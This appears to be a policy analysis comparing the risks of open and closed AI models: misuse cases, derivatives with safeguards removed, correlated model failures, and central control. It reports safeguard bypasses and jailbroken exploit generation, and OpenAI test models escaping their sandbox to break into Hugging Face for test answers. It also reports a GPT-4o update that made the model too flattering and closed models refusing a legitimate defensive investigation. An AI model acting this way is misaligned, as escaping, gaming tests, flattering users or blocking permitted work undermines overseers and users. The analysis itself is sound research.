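If capable open models help attackers so much, serious harm should eventually show up. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects* and has long supported open models, argued on 6 October 2026 that it hadn't. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for 39 days, and in laboratory tests it was close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. Yet Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. Lambert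 thought a leak would have led to more incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing trend.

Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético*, also reports, from the same post, that public information ties most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. In a recent example, OALABS Research documented a single hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, according to Risky Business' *Open weight model advances make the Mythos debate moot*.

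Thirty-nine days is a short time for evidence of misuse to emerge. A victim has to notice the break-in, investigators have to recover the attacker's files, and those files have to show which model the attacker used. Dream disclosed the Taiwan attack about six weeks after it happened, and even then nobody could name the model. An attack using GLM-5.3 in its first week could easily have remained publicly unreported until well after Lambert's post.

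Later in October, a wave of serious software flaws and reported break-ins, which some people called "Black October", made Lambert less comfortable with the earlier argument. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) concludes that the argument largely stands, "but I'm nervous about it". Lambert accepts that "fine" was a poor word for a period in which companies will have to rework their software at great expense. Lambert also notes that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, someone who can attack Firefox users through a malicious website still has to get people to visit it.

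Lambert's disagreement with Anthropic is narrower than the headlines suggest. He was answering predictions of catastrophe, such as podcast host Rob Wiblin's remark in April that Mythos in criminal hands "would be an actual disaster". Fasano and colleagues made the more modest claim in September that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do. This is compatible with the rise in incidents that Lambert expected. The autumn's record is evidence against an immediate disaster, but it provides almost no evidence about a gradual increase.

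### Why the cases can't rank the two kinds of model

The way investigators learned about each model matters more than the number of cases on each side.

| Case | Model | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Activist and ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude | Anthropic's own records |
| Break-ins at 14 companies | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Outside report by OALABS Research |
| Malware in Ukraine | Qwen2.5-Coder | Google's analysis of the malware |
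| Taiwan's government | Unknown | Dream recovered the agents' workspace, but no one has named the model |
| 25 servers in four countries | Possibly DeepSeek, Kimi or Claude | Dream recovered the attacker's files |
| European government agency | Unknown | Palo Alto Networks inferred an AI agent from the attacker's commands |

The last case shows how weak the evidence can be. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks saw commands formatted as if for a machine to read, and inferred that an AI agent had issued them. They first thought the attacker got in through the flaws involved in the 25-server attack, then withdrew that claim, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). If specialists with access to the victim's systems can be unsure how the attacker got in, they will often be unable to tell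 which model helped.

A closed provider knows which model its customer used. Suppose 100 attackers use closed models and 300 run open ones privately. If providers catch and report 20% of the first group, and investigators identify the model in 2% of the second, the public record will contain 20 closed-model cases and 6 open-model cases. Closed models would look more than three times as popular with attackers, even though three times as many attackers used open ones.

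Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the same record would also be consistent with attackers mostly preferring closed models. Lambert's observation about the known cases is correct, but it doesn't show which kind of model does more harm. It would help if hosts of open models published threat reports too, though a host that stores no prompts has little to review.

### Sexual images and the traces they leave

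Image abuse is the best-documented misuse of open models, because the people who make the images often share them, and some also share the modified models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

For its 2023 report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such imagery and works to have it removed, searched one dark-web forum and found 20,254 AI-generated images posted in a single month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them criminal under UK law. The IWF warned that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where no one could detect them. Videos followed as the tools improved. The IWF found 3,440 AI-generated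 abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

These figures are a minimum, since they cover only what analysts found. Analysts also usually cannot tell from a picture which model produced it, so the evidence of a link to open models comes mainly from what offenders say to each other and the tools they exchange.

Researchers have directly counted tools that can be used to make sexual images of adults without their consent. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants, each designed to produce pictures of an identifiable person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Many, but not all, were meant for sexual images, and a download doesn't show what the user made. Still, thousands of files built to imitate named people are much firmer evidence than forum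 talk about a general-purpose model.

Closed models have also been misused. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that xAI's Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. Because Grok was a closed model, xAI could have blocked these requests from the start. After a public outcry, it restricted the feature for all users at once. A website that shares the open variants can delete them, but people who have already downloaded them can keep using their copies.

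Outsiders could count the pictures in the Grok case partly because the model, unusually, posted them publicly on the social network X. If users had made the same images on their own computers, outsiders would have had almost nothing to sample.

### Marginal risk in a single case

A decision about releasing a model should depend on its marginal risk, meaning the risk the release would add. Counts of crimes and lists of the model's capabilities don't measure this. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess it. Each analysis takes one specific threat, considers existing defences and the tools attackers already have, examines how easily society could defend itself against any new risk, and states its assumptions. The paper also reviews earlier work on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other threats, and finds too little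 evidence to estimate the added risk.

The hacker who broke into 14 companies did so without an open-weight model, so the break-ins are not evidence against open models, even though Risky Business reports that such models now speed up the work of expert hackers too. An open model would add only what the hacker could do with it after the closed providers intervened.

Suppose the hacker breaks into two companies a week using closed models, and the providers notice and ban the hacker after seven weeks, when the total is 14. By switching to an equally capable open model run privately, the hacker could reach 104 by the end of the year. If the bans held for good, the open model would account for 90 of those break-ins. But if the hacker could get a new account or a stolen key within a week of each ban, and each new one lasted another seven weeks, the hacker could break into about 92 companies using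 closed models alone, and the open model would add only about 12.

So the marginal risk of an open model depends heavily on how well closed providers keep abusers out, and it rises as their monitoring improves. The activist worked for a month using stolen keys, which suggests that bans can be easy to get around. Anthropic's report doesn't include the number of banned people who came back. That number would help settle the argument more than additional case studies would.

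## Surveys and field measurements of products built on open models

Most people who build on open models are not attackers, so case reports of misuse show little about what builders do with a model's safeguards. The evidence about builders comes mainly from surveys and from counts of what they leave publicly visible.

### What builders report

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

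Of the developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Multiplying these rates by the adoption figures gives about 40% of all respondents with an open model in production and 45% with a closed one, even though more respondents used open models.

The gap in production rates between closed and open models is widest at large companies. The rate for closed models rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at companies with more than 1,000 staff, while the rate for open models rises only from 53% to 57%. SlashData concludes that the tools around open models are the problem, since large companies could have spent money to overcome other obstacles. The figures would also fit if legal departments at large companies preferred a supplier who takes on compliance, and Mozilla lists security and privacy certifications among the advantages of closed services.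 Mozilla promotes open models and wants more investment in their tools, so the gap is awkward for it, but blaming the tools suits its interests.

When asked about obstacles to using open models, 26% of 1,411 respondents named security, privacy or compliance, and 24% named maintenance and updates. Only about 1,180 people in the survey used open models, so the 1,411 probably include some who had tried them and given up. Mozilla found that people who had given up named operational problems more often than those who still used open models, but both groups named compliance about equally often.

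To patch a model it runs itself, a builder has to install the new version, repeat any fine-tuning and test the result. If a quarter of builders find this kind of maintenance hard, some of them are probably running versions with known faults. The survey can't show how many, because builders who update often may report more difficulty than those who never update.

The security figure is even harder to interpret, because a bank worried about leaking customer data and a bank worried about strangers manipulating its chatbot would give the same answer. None of the ten obstacles in the published results concerns a model's refusals. A builder also can't report a loss of safeguards it never tested for, and 18% of respondents said they had difficulty evaluating or comparing models.

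### Counting derivatives

Public repositories are a more direct record of what builders do. By one widely quoted count, Alibaba's Qwen alone has more than 113,000 derivatives on Hugging Face.

Such counts depend on a tag in which the uploader names the parent model, so they miss derivatives whose uploaders leave it out. They also vary with what the researcher includes. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts only derivatives with more than five downloads and leaves out copies merely converted to run on a home computer. In January 2026, one small Llama model had 845 fine-tuned versions, but 1,717 derivatives if the count also included add-on files, merged models and compressed copies.

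Derivatives also account for much of what people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models given further pretraining, and 4% to compressed models. At least 41% of downloads were therefore of modified models, and about 7% were of models modified in at least two rounds.

### Safeguards removed on purpose

Some people publish derivatives specifically to remove the safeguards. Three groups of researchers have counted these stripped models in different ways.

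In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for words used to advertise missing safeguards and found 8,608 repositories by September 2025. They had been downloaded at least 43.1 million times, a minimum because nearly a tenth of them had no download figure. One popular general-purpose model had almost as many downloads, at 38.4 million. Download counts don't measure the number of users, which is unknown.

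Sokhansanj then sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the answers and agreed with Sokhansanj's own judgement on 99.7% of a sample of 300. But partial answers counted as compliance, and the test didn't measure whether an answer would have worked. Sokhansanj also chose the 20 models to represent the main families, not at random, so the 80% figure is only a rough guide to other modified models.

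In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for models whose safeguards had been removed but whose descriptions might not mention this. They mapped how 17,104 models were related to each other and to known training datasets, then trained a program to identify models without safeguards from those links. A model fine-tuned on a dataset of harmful answers, for example, would look suspicious. The program flagged 11,598 models, and all 84 that the researchers checked at random would produce harmful content.

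For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs used keywords and the accounts of known producers to collect 17,727 repositories, which GPT-5 then sorted. The paper reports that 12,360 of them were associated with removing safeguards.

| Study | Method | Count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Keywords | 8,608 repositories | The keywords include "roleplay", which also finds models made for fiction |
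| Lin and colleagues | Links to known models and datasets | 11,598 models | Includes raw models that never had safeguards |
| 10a Labs | Keywords and known producers, sorted by GPT-5 | 12,360 repositories | Nobody checked the sorting by hand |

These counts can't be used to measure growth, because each group defined the models differently. Including raw models affects the download figures most. One raw model in Lin's count had more than 19 million downloads, and many of the people who downloaded it probably only wanted a base for their own training.

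Of the repositories that 10a Labs found, 3,471 were original stripped models and 8,164 were compressed copies, which are easier to run on a home computer. The rest were merged models and datasets. If Hugging Face removes an original, it achieves little because copies from separate accounts stay available. But three accounts had made 52% of the copies, so action against a few accounts could slow the spread of new copies.

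The number of new original models stripped of safeguards rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in November 2025. Even so, stripped models are a small minority of derivatives. If all 12,360 repositories of stripped models held Qwen derivatives, they would make up about 11% of Qwen's total, and they actually come from many model families. People make most derivatives for other purposes, and fine-tuning experiments suggest that the safeguards in those models may or may not have survived.

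Counting models also doesn't show how many reach customers. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended stripped models, and GPT-5 classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. But a GitHub project may have no users. Lin and colleagues came closer to measuring products by identifying the models behind 188 web applications listed in directories of AI tools. Of these, 52 (28%) used a stripped or raw model. This rate shouldn't be applied to all AI products, because applications whose models outsiders can identify may be unusual.

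### Testing ordinary derivatives

Han and Takahashi (2026), two researchers at a Japanese government institute, provide some of the little evidence on derivatives as people publish them. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, they tested seven derivatives of a small Llama model, along with the base model from which Meta made its chat version. On average, these eight models scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the chat version.

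Leaving out the raw model reduces the average loss to 3.1 points. Two of the other seven differ from the chat version by 18.3% in the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, as much as the raw model does. Their makers probably started from the raw model, so these two never had the chat version's safeguards. The remaining five lost an average of 0.9 points.

This suggests that a product may also lack the developer's safety training because its builder started from the raw model, which many developers publish alongside the chat version. Experiments that fine-tune only chat models do not cover these cases.

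Han and Takahashi's scores may also be too coarse to measure the loss well. One derivative whose maker deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points lower than the chat version. The three AI models that graded the answers often disagreed, and in a related test all three agreed only 22% of the time. Four derivatives of a small Qwen model showed no average loss of safety. Han and Takahashi chose the models by hand, and they had a reason to look for damage because they also propose a method for repairing models.

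### What builders are told

A builder choosing a derivative usually has only its description to judge it by. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives of four small models and used a language model to check whether their descriptions documented anything related to safety. It found such documentation for only 147 of them, or 5.5%. For a larger Llama model, the figure was 324 of 3,353 derivatives, or 9.7%. These percentages are high estimates, because a statement that the maker had removed the model's refusals could count as safety documentation.

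The original developers tell builders more, though often not much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, including safety tests, use policies and reports of misuse. The average score was 41. Companies were especially secretive about how people used their models after release and what effects this had.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the five developers of open models outscored the eight developers of closed ones in every broad area. The published scores imply averages of about 50 and 35, but IBM (95) and AI21 Labs (66) account for the open developers' lead. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more popular, averaged 30, while Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged about 40. Builders therefore tend to get less information when they pick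 a popular open model than a popular closed one.

The index scores companies on disclosure, so a company can score well by publishing alarming test results. The same disclosure can also be less useful to a builder who uses an open model. When a closed developer publishes tests of its model with the filters on, customers usually get the same model and filters. An open developer's tests cover the weights as released, and the builder may then change them.

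### Servers left open to the internet

Some builders accidentally reveal which models they run. Ollama, a free program for running open models, by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. If the owner changes one setting, anyone on the internet may be able to use the model, often without a password.

The security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys searched for such servers for 293 days and published the results in early 2026. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 servers in 130 countries over the whole period, though far fewer were online at any one time. This total probably includes some servers more than once, because home internet addresses often change. The researchers saw 36% of the servers only once, while about 23,000 accounted for 76% of all sightings. A separate snapshot in Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600 servers, of which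 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions.

Most of the servers ran small models from a few well-known families. Llama was the most common, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2. Nearly half offered models that could use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems. If a stranger finds and uses such a server, the owner pays for the electricity, and the stranger may be able to use the tools as well as generate text.

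At least 201 servers ran models with standard instructions to ignore safety limits. That is about 0.1% of all the servers, or 0.9% of the number in the core. The count is a minimum because the researchers could read the instructions on only some servers. *Open Source AI Creates Big Security Risks Beyond Tech Guardrails* reports, from the same research, that about 7.5% of visible deployments had settings that could help with harm such as fraud or data theft. This figure covers a broader category, so it doesn't conflict with the lower one.

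Neither figure measures how many models had lost their safeguards. A server with ordinary instructions may be running a model whose safeguards have been removed, and a model with intact safeguards may keep refusing requests even when its instructions tell it not to. The scan also over-represents careless owners because it misses servers behind a firewall, such as one run by a hospital, however good or bad their models' safeguards are.

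### Hosts as a middle layer

A host can see how its customers use an open model, and it could screen their requests as they arrive without storing them.

Hosts already limit misuse somewhat by choosing which models to offer. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one stripped model among the 529 available through OpenRouter. Most people who want such a model therefore have to run it themselves or find a more permissive service. 10a Labs describes one such service, a company that commissioned a stripped model and sells access to it.

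There is less evidence on whether hosts monitor the models they do offer. The policies of Fireworks, Together AI and AWS set out what each company may log and when it may act, but they don't show how often a host looks for abuse or bans anyone.

Developers of open models can't easily fill the gap. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that these developers often struggle to get data from the companies that run their models, if those companies have agreed to share any. The paper is mainly about data for improving models, but reports of misuse would face the same barrier. A company running a model might ban someone for trying to write malware without the developer ever learning that its model had helped.

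Cloud companies have a weaker form of control, since they can warn a customer or switch off a machine. About a third of the exposed servers were on the largest cloud companies' networks. Another third were on home and telecom networks, where often nobody has the same power. The researchers couldn't identify the network type for 19% of the servers, which makes it harder to know whom to warn.

### The missing measurement

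None of these studies can show how much of a model's alignment remains in finished products. There is fairly good evidence that models with their safeguards deliberately removed comply with most harmful requests. But people make many more derivatives for ordinary reasons, and the field evidence on those comes mostly from small, hand-picked samples. The researchers also tested these models alone, without the instructions and filters that a product adds.

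The missing study would sample live products at random and identify the model behind each one. Researchers would send the same harmful requests to the product and to the developer's original model, then compare the refusals. With 400 products, they could estimate the share with weaker safeguards than the original model to within about five percentage points. Including products built on closed models would show whether safeguards weaken only in products built on open models. Weighting the results by number of users would keep hundreds of abandoned chatbots from counting more than one popular app.

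Identifying the models would be the hardest part, because products often don't reveal which model they run on. Casper and colleagues list model tracing as an open technical problem. Until tracing methods improve, researchers would need builders or hosts to cooperate, and the most willing builders may also be the most careful about safeguards.

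## Shared failures and central control: experiments and incidents

If researchers could identify the model behind each product, they would also learn how many products could fail together. Suppose ten products each fail on 1% of days. The table compares ten that share one model, and fail only because of it, with ten whose models fail independently.

| Over 1,000 days | One shared model | Ten unrelated models |
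|---|---|---|
| Total product failures | 100 | 100 |
| Days when at least one product fails | 10 | About 96 |
| Days when all ten fail | 10 | Practically none |

The total number of failures is the same, so customers of any one product would notice no difference. Shared failures matter to people who need a substitute. A patient whose clinic's chatbot breaks can use another clinic's, unless the same fault broke both.

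Most real models fall between these extremes. If two products fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they fail together with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With two products that each fail 1% of the time, the result is 0.01% if ρ is 0 and 1% if ρ is 1. A correlation of 0.3 gives 0.31%, so even a modest correlation makes a joint failure about 30 times as likely as pure chance would.

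### When a better shared model makes decisions worse

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry, which the July letter's signatories share, is that the algorithm will break. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that monoculture can do harm even when the algorithm doesn't break.

In their mathematical model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

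Suppose two firms are hiring from the same three applicants, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard formula for ranking errors, each firm's average hire is worth 6.21 if both use recruiters. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 6.38, so both have a reason to switch. If both switch, each firm's average falls to 6.18, but a firm that then went back to its recruiter while the other kept the algorithm would average only 6.14.

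The firm that hires second bears the loss, because a shared ranking leaves it with the algorithm's second choice. It would often get its first choice if it used its own recruiter, since two recruiters make different mistakes.

This effect is real, but it occurs only under narrow conditions. In the example, the firms end up worse off only if the algorithm puts the best applicant first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time, and with a better algorithm they gain from sharing. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The argument also depends on the firms competing for the same people, so it doesn't apply to two hospitals that use one model to summarise their own patients' notes.

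### The same person, rejected everywhere

An applicant may care less about the average hire than about being rejected by every employer for the same bad reason. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject 0.1%. If all three wrongly reject 2% instead, the ratio is 20.

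Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components raise this ratio. They trained small prediction models on credit and census records, giving each model either the same records or different records from the same source. Models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often, although error rates were nearly identical in both setups. A regulator who checked each model's accuracy separately would have missed the difference.

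Sharing a base model had less consistent effects, which matters because one open model can have thousands of derivatives. Failures overlapped less among image classifiers built on the base model CLIP than among classifiers trained from scratch on one small dataset. Among text classifiers, failures overlapped most when the base model's weights were left unchanged. Fine-tuning that kept 99.92% of the weights led to about as much overlap as fine-tuning all of them, so the number of shared weights is a poor predictor of shared failures.

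These were small classifiers, and chatbots may not behave the same way. Still, a compressed copy of Qwen probably keeps most of Qwen's faults, while a heavily fine-tuned one may lose some and gain others. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that members of a family resemble each other significantly. One IBM model had 146 derivatives, and counting all 147 as independent models would greatly overstate the variety.

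### Rival developers, similar mistakes

Using models from different developers reduces shared failures less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 349 models on one leaderboard answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with the 12.7% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

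On the first leaderboard, sharing an architecture raised agreement between models by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6. Models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It is

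(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions if their errors were unrelated. If they agree on 90%, the score is about 0.47. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers and found that the scores rose with ability. Harder questions explained little of the rise.

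*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of how much of this agreement is excessive depends on the choice of baseline, models and questions. Using random guessing as the baseline makes excess agreement easier to find, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome of each question is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any data or methods. This makes the high correlations weaker evidence of a common flaw than they appear to be.

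*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 gave the same answer, which might mean that the answer key was wrong.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide shared ignorance, because with enough models at least one will guess correctly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 frontier models, found almost no multiple-choice science questions that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were some that every model got wrong. In the subjects where this happened, estimates based on pairs of models understated the rate of total failure by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

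An applicant rejected by twenty employers is no better off if their models erred because the résumé was hard to interpret rather than because they share training data. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With twenty firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview when each firm picked a language model at random. That figure would be 0.3% if the firms ranked applicants at random and 75% if they all used the same model.

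Part of that 20% is probably legitimate, since good recruiters would also agree that some people don't fit the job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out altogether. It gives more weight to another objection to monoculture, that a variety of algorithms gathers more information than one.

All these experiments measure wrong answers or forecasts, not failed safeguards. A jailbreak that works on several developers' models would be a more dangerous shared failure, and exam questions provide little evidence of how common such jailbreaks are.

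### A second model as a check

Companies often use one model to check another's work, which helps only when the checker detects the first model's mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied how often two models accept the same false claim, using 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights.

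Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors, as judged from their internal activity, from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% when the activity was read another way. Across individual pairs, this share ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

The formula for joint failure explains why the benefit was so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. So the more accurate checker is usually the better choice, even if it comes from the same family. A second model is still much better than a perfect copy of the first, which would accept the same 20% of false claims.

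### An update that reached everyone

Because OpenAI ran GPT-4o centrally, the April 2025 update that made the model too flattering reached users at the same time, and the company could then reverse it for all of them. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw from the people who have downloaded it.

A builder running gpt-oss on its own machines, however, would have received a bad update only if it chose to install one. When builders update at different times, a bad release can't reach all their products at once, but fixes also spread more slowly.

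A closed developer can release an update gradually, which limits how many people a fault reaches while still letting the developer reverse the update for all of them. If only 1% of users receive it in the first three days, a fault reaches a hundredth as many people in that time as it would in a full release. But a subtle fault may take longer to notice among fewer users.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

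A government can use the same switch. A US government order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's foreign employees but left its other models available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

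The outage lasted two weeks for some users of Mythos 5 and almost three weeks for users of Fable 5. On 26 June, the department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" in a letter that Fortune (2026) describes. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access on 1 July.

The most detailed account of the reason for the order comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the order look excessive. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. If so, the order did little to keep the capability from attackers.

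Government statements neither confirm nor refute this. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said only that the department had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals. Anthropic did add a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

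This was a fairly mild test of developers' dependence on a closed model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few products can have relied on it, and developers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have left them with only other companies' models. The order affected the security partners more, because it took away a tool they were using for defence.

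Foreign governments noticed, and the UK began assessing how losing access to American models would affect its economy and security, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI instead. Downloading a model's weights would protect them from suddenly losing access, though they would still need computing power and someone to maintain the model.

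According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act, which US lawmakers introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to suspend their most powerful models if the government orders it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Central control can fail inside the developer's own laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. To measure the most they could do, it had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses in its products. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had left their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's answers.

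*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Most of its roughly 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already revoked them.

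Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't ensure that its developer knows what the model is doing. In its later technical report, OpenAI said that the safeguards it uses in production would have recognised the activity as unsafe. That claim favours its products, but if it is right, the failure was that OpenAI didn't apply those safeguards during the test. Because OpenAI had the only copy of the prototype, it was able to deactivate and encrypt the model after the incident, which it could not have done if the weights had been published.

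Open models can also have a single point of failure in the site that distributes them. Many builders download their open models from Hugging Face, so someone who altered the files there could compromise products built on many unrelated models at once. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models in this incident, and the company says it checked its published software and found it clean.

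Claude Opus and Fable, both closed models, refused to help with much of Hugging Face's investigation. Hugging Face said their guardrails "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". Anthropic had tightened Fable's filters two weeks earlier, which may have made the problem worse, but Opus refused too. Switching to GLM-5.2 on the team's own machines also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.

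Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the case to argue that guardrails can create security problems by making it impossible to find and fix flaws. "Impossible" is too strong, because OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders, but defenders need such access before an attack. If a defender keeps a second closed model in reserve, that model's developer may block the same requests, which would be a correlated failure caused by similar safety policies.

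### Fast repair or limited exposure

Whether one centrally repaired model is safer than many separate ones depends on how harm grows when products fail together. Suppose every model develops one serious fault a year. In one market, a single company runs the only model and repairs it in 3 days. In another, ten equally popular models supply the market, and builders take 20 days to install each fix. The table measures harm in days of failure across the whole market and ignores the rare overlaps between unrelated faults.

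| | Harm if failures simply add up | Harm if it grows with the square of the share failing |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 3-day repair | 3 | 3 |
| Ten unrelated models, 20-day repair | 20 | 2 |
| Ten models that fail in two groups of five, 20-day repair | 20 | 10 |

When the total harm is just the sum of the harm to each customer, the number of models makes no difference and only the speed of repair matters. Flattery and bad loan advice are mostly of this kind, since one customer's loss doesn't make another's worse. Central repair has a strong advantage in these cases, provided the developer notices the fault.

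Diversity among models matters more when people depend on substitutes. If one hospital's system fails, other hospitals can take its patients, unless their systems fail at the same time. In the second column, ten unrelated models do better because central repair is less than ten times as fast. Much of that advantage disappears if the models share faults. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine frontier models used as a panel of judges provided only about as much independent information as two independent votes, so the last row may be closer to reality than the one above it.

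A fast fix does little against harm that happens within hours and can't be undone, as in the three-hour ShinyHunters attack. If a jailbreak allowed many such attacks at once, limiting how many people could use the model would protect more victims than fixing it the next day. Neither remedy is available once a model's weights are published, although a weaker model would do less damage.

Central repair also can't help when the failure is the model's withdrawal. A builder can prepare for that with a fallback model, even if the rest of the market depends on one supplier. If the main model and the fallback are each unavailable 1% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, the product is down 0.31% of the time instead of 1%. A fallback from the same developer would have been enough in June, when the order didn't apply to Opus, but not for Hugging Face in July. An open model on the builder's own machines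 would work in both cases, if the builder keeps it up to date and has tested it on the work that the main model might refuse.

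## How the law divides safety duties between developers and builders

A hospital that fine-tunes Qwen may weaken the model's refusals without noticing, and Alibaba, which developed Qwen, can't fix the hospital's copy. Under the laws of the European Union and three American states, the developer of the original model has most of the safety duties, and a company that changes the model usually has few or none.

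### What the EU asks of a model's provider

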